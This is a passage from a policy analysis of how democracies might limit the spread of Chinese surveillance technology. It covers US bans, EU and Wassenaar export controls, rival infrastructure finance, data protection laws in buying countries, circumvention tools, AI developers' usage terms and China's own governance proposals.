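Other American measures reduce what Chinese companies can earn or raise in the United States. Americans may not buy shares in companies on a Treasury list that covers Chinese defence and surveillance technology, as FindKnowDo's *Republican Senators Push to Delist Chinese Technology Firm* explains. Hikvision has been on the list since 2021. The restriction would hurt a company that needed foreign capital, but Hikvision made a net profit of RMB 14.2 billion (about $2 billion) in 2025 and planned to pay almost three quarters of it to shareholders, according to Hikvision (2026).

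A 2018 law also bars US federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The ban extends to organisations that spend federal grants. In August 2026, the list of prohibited suppliers at Georgia Tech, a public university, included Huawei subsidiaries in Germany, Thailand and South Africa.

The newest restriction is an order issued on 26 June 2026 by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. It bans further imports and marketing of older products that the FCC had approved before it classed their makers as security risks. The ban covers equipment added to the FCC's list of risky products in 2024 or earlier. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) names Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision among the companies affected. Customers may keep using equipment they already own, according to *FCC Targets ‘Covered List’ Firms in Telecom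 Authorization Overhaul* in the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch.

These bans protect American networks. They might also help people in Uganda indirectly if they weakened Hikvision financially, but there is little sign of that in its accounts. Its overseas revenue rose by 68%, from RMB 16.24 billion in 2019 (Hikvision, 2020) to RMB 27.22 billion in 2025, though the two figures may not use quite the same definition. Total revenue rose by 60%, so the overseas share increased slightly, from 28% to 29%. The company reported especially strong growth in emerging markets. Hikvision might have grown faster without the restrictions, but they did not stop it from expanding abroad.

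Bans also leave the US with less leverage over Chinese surveillance companies. Hikvision and Dahua have already largely withdrawn from the American and Canadian markets, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Like Sandvine, a company will give up autocratic customers only if it would otherwise lose something more valuable. A permanent ban that applies no matter whom the company sells to gives it no reason to be more selective. An offer to reopen the market in exchange for verified limits on sales might give it one, but few American politicians would trust Hikvision's cameras even then.

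### European and international rules on exports

The EU's main control is a 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. It covers "cyber-surveillance" items, meaning products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. Listed items always need an export licence. Others need one if the national authority tells the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that finds such a risk in its own checks must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

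Because the EU regulation covers "covert" surveillance, it may not apply to street cameras, which police often install in full view. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines treat facial recognition as covered only in some circumstances. National governments enforce the regulation and may disclose little. The German government refused to answer questions about licences for Pakistan's interception system, so it is hard to tell whether the regulation failed to stop the export or never applied to it.

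The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013, members added surveillance systems for internet networks, but only those that analyse and index the contents of traffic on a large network and are specially designed to search for individuals and map their contacts. A filter that only blocks websites and VPNs would probably not be covered. As far as its leaked files show, Geedge had only tested contact mapping in Xinjiang.

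China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is a member and can block tighter rules, because members decide by consensus. Each member applies the control list through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

In March 2023 the US and about two dozen other governments endorsed a code of conduct under the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. They promised to consider human rights when they license goods that could enable repression. The code is voluntary, but it could help stop a company that is refused a licence in one country from shipping from another. The American government cited the initiative in its decision on Sandvine. It is unclear whether the code has prevented other sales, because governments seldom publish the applications they refuse.

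These rules apply to exporters in the participating countries. If every member enforced them perfectly, autocrats would find it harder to buy from Europe or North America, but a Chinese company could still ship them the same equipment from Shenzhen. Restricting those sales would require China to license its own exports or agree to common limits.

### Rival finance and the comparison with pollution

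Democracies can also try to win the contract. The EU's Global Gateway, launched in 2021, aimed to mobilise up to €300 billion for infrastructure abroad by 2027. In 2022 the G7, a group of rich democracies, set a goal of $600 billion for a similar programme. Both cover railways, energy and health as well as digital networks, so it is hard to tell from the totals how much a government could get for telecommunications.

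Alternative financing could change which supplier a government chooses when the purchase depends on credit, as with the planned Philippine camera system. But matching Huawei's price would be expensive. If Uganda's $126 million contract was 30% cheaper than a rival's offer, the rival would have charged $180 million, and a donor would have had to pay the $54 million difference. Protesters in Kampala would still have faced the same kind of cameras, supplied by a different company. The subsidy would reduce Chinese influence, but it would reduce repression only if it came with limits on what the police could do.

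Western ownership of a network doesn't guarantee such limits. Frontiir had European investors, but Geedge's equipment still went into Frontiir's data centres in Myanmar. Safaricom's new network in Ethiopia reportedly also worked with Geedge, and Britain's state development investor was part of the consortium behind that network. If a government can order every operator to install a filter, a Western-funded operator has to comply, leave the country or fight the order in court.

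Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman have proposed regulating surveillance AI like other products that harm people other than the buyer and seller. In a 2024 commentary, they compare lost civil liberties to pollution, and AI trained on data from political repression to goods made with child labour.

Economists usually recommend charging polluters for the damage they do, and a similar charge could apply to surveillance technology. Suppose a surveillance system costs $100 million and a regulator values the damage it does at $60 million. A charge equal to the damage would raise the price to $160 million, and a government would buy the system only if it thought the system was worth at least that much. A poor government that wanted cameras mainly to deter theft might decide not to buy. A ruler afraid of losing power might still pay, using taxes from the people under surveillance.

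It is also unclear who would collect the charge. A state normally taxes a polluting factory to protect its citizens, but here the buyer's government causes the damage and won't tax itself. China could tax the exports but has shown no wish to. Democracies could tax only what enters their own markets. Whoever set the charge would also need an estimate of the damage, which existing research, including that by Beraja and colleagues, can't provide.

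The comparison with child labour looks easier to turn into law. Since 2022 the US has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and kept them out unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar rule could exclude recognition software unless the developer documents where its training data came from. Inspectors could not learn this from the software alone, so the developer would have to provide the proof. This rule too would govern imports into democracies, but a developer that wanted those customers might have to retrain the algorithm it sells everywhere on acceptable data.

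### Laws in the buying country

The big advantage of rules on use over export controls is that they apply regardless of who supplied the equipment. If a court stops the police from scanning faces at demonstrations, the ruling covers cameras from Huawei, NEC or a local company. This matters because suppliers from South Korea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and France also compete for African contracts, according to CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026). In the formula (1 − *p*) × *E*, a rule on use reduces *E* itself.

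Few buyers have rules limiting how they use the technology. Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 African countries in the Institute of Development Studies survey had a legal framework that adequately balanced security and rights. The law firm CMS says none of them assessed the risks to human rights before installing the systems. Wakabi wants governments to publish their contracts, restrict facial recognition and require independent assessments, with oversight by courts and parliaments.

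Publishing contracts would let journalists find out what a system can do, how much it costs and how long the government is committed to the seller. But disclosure doesn't restrain a government that nobody can hold to account. The Chinese state's own procurement notices are excellent evidence about surveillance in Xinjiang, for example, but Uyghurs can't use them to challenge it.

Data protection law can do more to limit how governments use the technology. Kenya passed such a law in 2019, and two years later its High Court ruled the rollout of a national digital identity card unlawful because the government had not assessed the risks to people's data. The government later introduced a replacement, but the ruling gives campaigners a precedent for challenging the planned facial recognition cameras, which would be linked to the national registration database.

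Such laws can work to some extent even under a government that V-Dem classes as autocratic, as they did in Serbia. The police bought Huawei cameras for Belgrade, and in 2019 the data protection commissioner rejected the interior ministry's assessment of their risks. In 2021 and again in 2022, public opposition led the government to withdraw draft laws that would have authorised facial recognition. The cameras stayed up, however, and without an inspection residents cannot be sure that the police never use the recognition software.

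Independent courts usually regulate facial recognition instead of abolishing it. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist. The force wrote new rules and resumed using it. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. The Act still allows police to search recorded footage under certain conditions, and such searches could identify demonstrators the next day. It also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that police in the EU may not use.

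A court ruling against surveillance can have no effect if the government ignores it. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from images online and later arrested him in the metro, apparently with the help of facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and no longer carried out the court's judgments.

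New laws may even make matters worse. Bulelani Jili, quoted by CMS, warns that governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens. Uganda's 2010 law on intercepting communications gave officials powers to intercept as well as procedures to follow. In an autocracy, requiring a judge to approve each search may do little to limit surveillance, because judges may approve requests routinely.

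Physical limits on surveillance survive a coup better than legal ones. A privacy law would not have restrained the generals who took over Naypyidaw's cameras, but they could not have searched a face database that the elected government had never built. A democracy that fears a coup can protect people by deleting footage after a few days and keeping the identity register separate from the cameras. A later government could connect the two, but it would need time and engineers.

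Foreign lenders may also have some influence, because a bank could make a loan for cameras conditional on an independent assessment and publication of the contract. Standard Chartered had the opportunity to set such conditions in Uganda, but a Chinese state bank has little reason to do so.

### Circumvention tools and AI companies' rules

Konstantinos Komaitis (2025), in *The Internet Coup Is Here. And the World Is Still Asleep*, responded to the Geedge leak by demanding export controls, transparency rules for vendors and penalties for complicity, among other measures. Geedge could ignore most of these demands while it sells from China. Komaitis also called for support for circumvention tools, which could help people in Myanmar even if Beijing and the junta do not cooperate.

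Psiphon's growth in Myanmar is good evidence that free tools can reach people despite a sophisticated filter. These tools need constant funding because the censor keeps finding their servers. Much of that funding has come from the US government through the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that supports circumvention software. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media moved to cancel its grant to the fund, and the fund went to court. Even a temporary loss of funding can do lasting damage, because users may not trust a tool again after it stops working.

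China's crackdown has made VPNs, which used to be easy to obtain, much less accessible to ordinary users, according to ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026). A tool can work well for people who have installed it but still not help most of the population if it is hard to get. Satellite connections avoid the national network altogether, but they need a terminal that police can find and confiscate. None of these tools protects people from surveillance by street cameras.

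OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit various kinds of surveillance in the terms of use for their models, and can close the accounts of customers who break those terms. OpenAI has closed the accounts of users with apparent links to Chinese security bodies, but some of them were already building their tools on other models.

Developers of open-weight models cannot stop misuse by closing accounts, so they can rely only on their licences. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use the model. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits some uses, but the developers of the Qianyue monitoring tool could run Llama on their own computers, where Meta could not monitor its use. Meta could sue if it found out, but that would do little to deter a Chinese police contractor or a Ugandan ministry.

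Developers of open-weight models could withhold functions that are especially useful for repression or refuse to help clients adapt the models. Withholding functions would be difficult with language models, since a model that can find threats in messages can also find jokes about the president. Hosting companies could still watch for large monitoring projects on rented servers, but a government with its own servers would avoid that scrutiny too.

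### China's proposals and objections

China's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security calls on companies not to install backdoors or exploit customers' dependence on their products, and it opposes mass surveillance by one state against another. If China enforced these principles on its exporters, that would address much of the concern about hidden access and leverage. It would not protect Ugandans from surveillance by their own police, because the initiative leaves each state in charge of its own internet.

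The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in 2023, similarly emphasises sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI, and opposes unilateral restrictions on technology. Supporting it would not require an autocratic government to stop buying surveillance cameras.

China's government regards sanctions over Xinjiang as interference in its internal affairs. Companies also object to the procedure. Uniview said its listing had no factual basis and that no American agency had ever investigated it, according to Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*. The complaint has some merit, because officials can list a company if they have reasonable cause based on specific facts, and they need a majority vote to add it but a unanimous vote to remove it. A public summary of the evidence would make the listings fairer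 and more useful to other buyers. However, Uniview's objection doesn't rebut the procurement records that show its equipment going to Chinese security projects.

Chinese experts quoted in Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) urged Washington to stop using new trade restrictions as bargaining leverage. Beijing also uses trade restrictions this way. In April 2025 it barred 11 American organisations from trading with China or making new investments there, and it has now extended its suspension of those measures by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

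China also has the legal means to control surveillance exports. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a rule, now suspended, that requires strict checks on who will use graphite exported to the United States and for what purpose. Chinese officials could apply the same checks to facial recognition systems exported to Myanmar.

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of the points made public concerned surveillance exports. Axios reported in September that they had agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Voice of America reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two sides had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. The trade talks that autumn did affect surveillance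 companies, because both governments extended their suspensions and left the rule on subsidiaries out of force until January.
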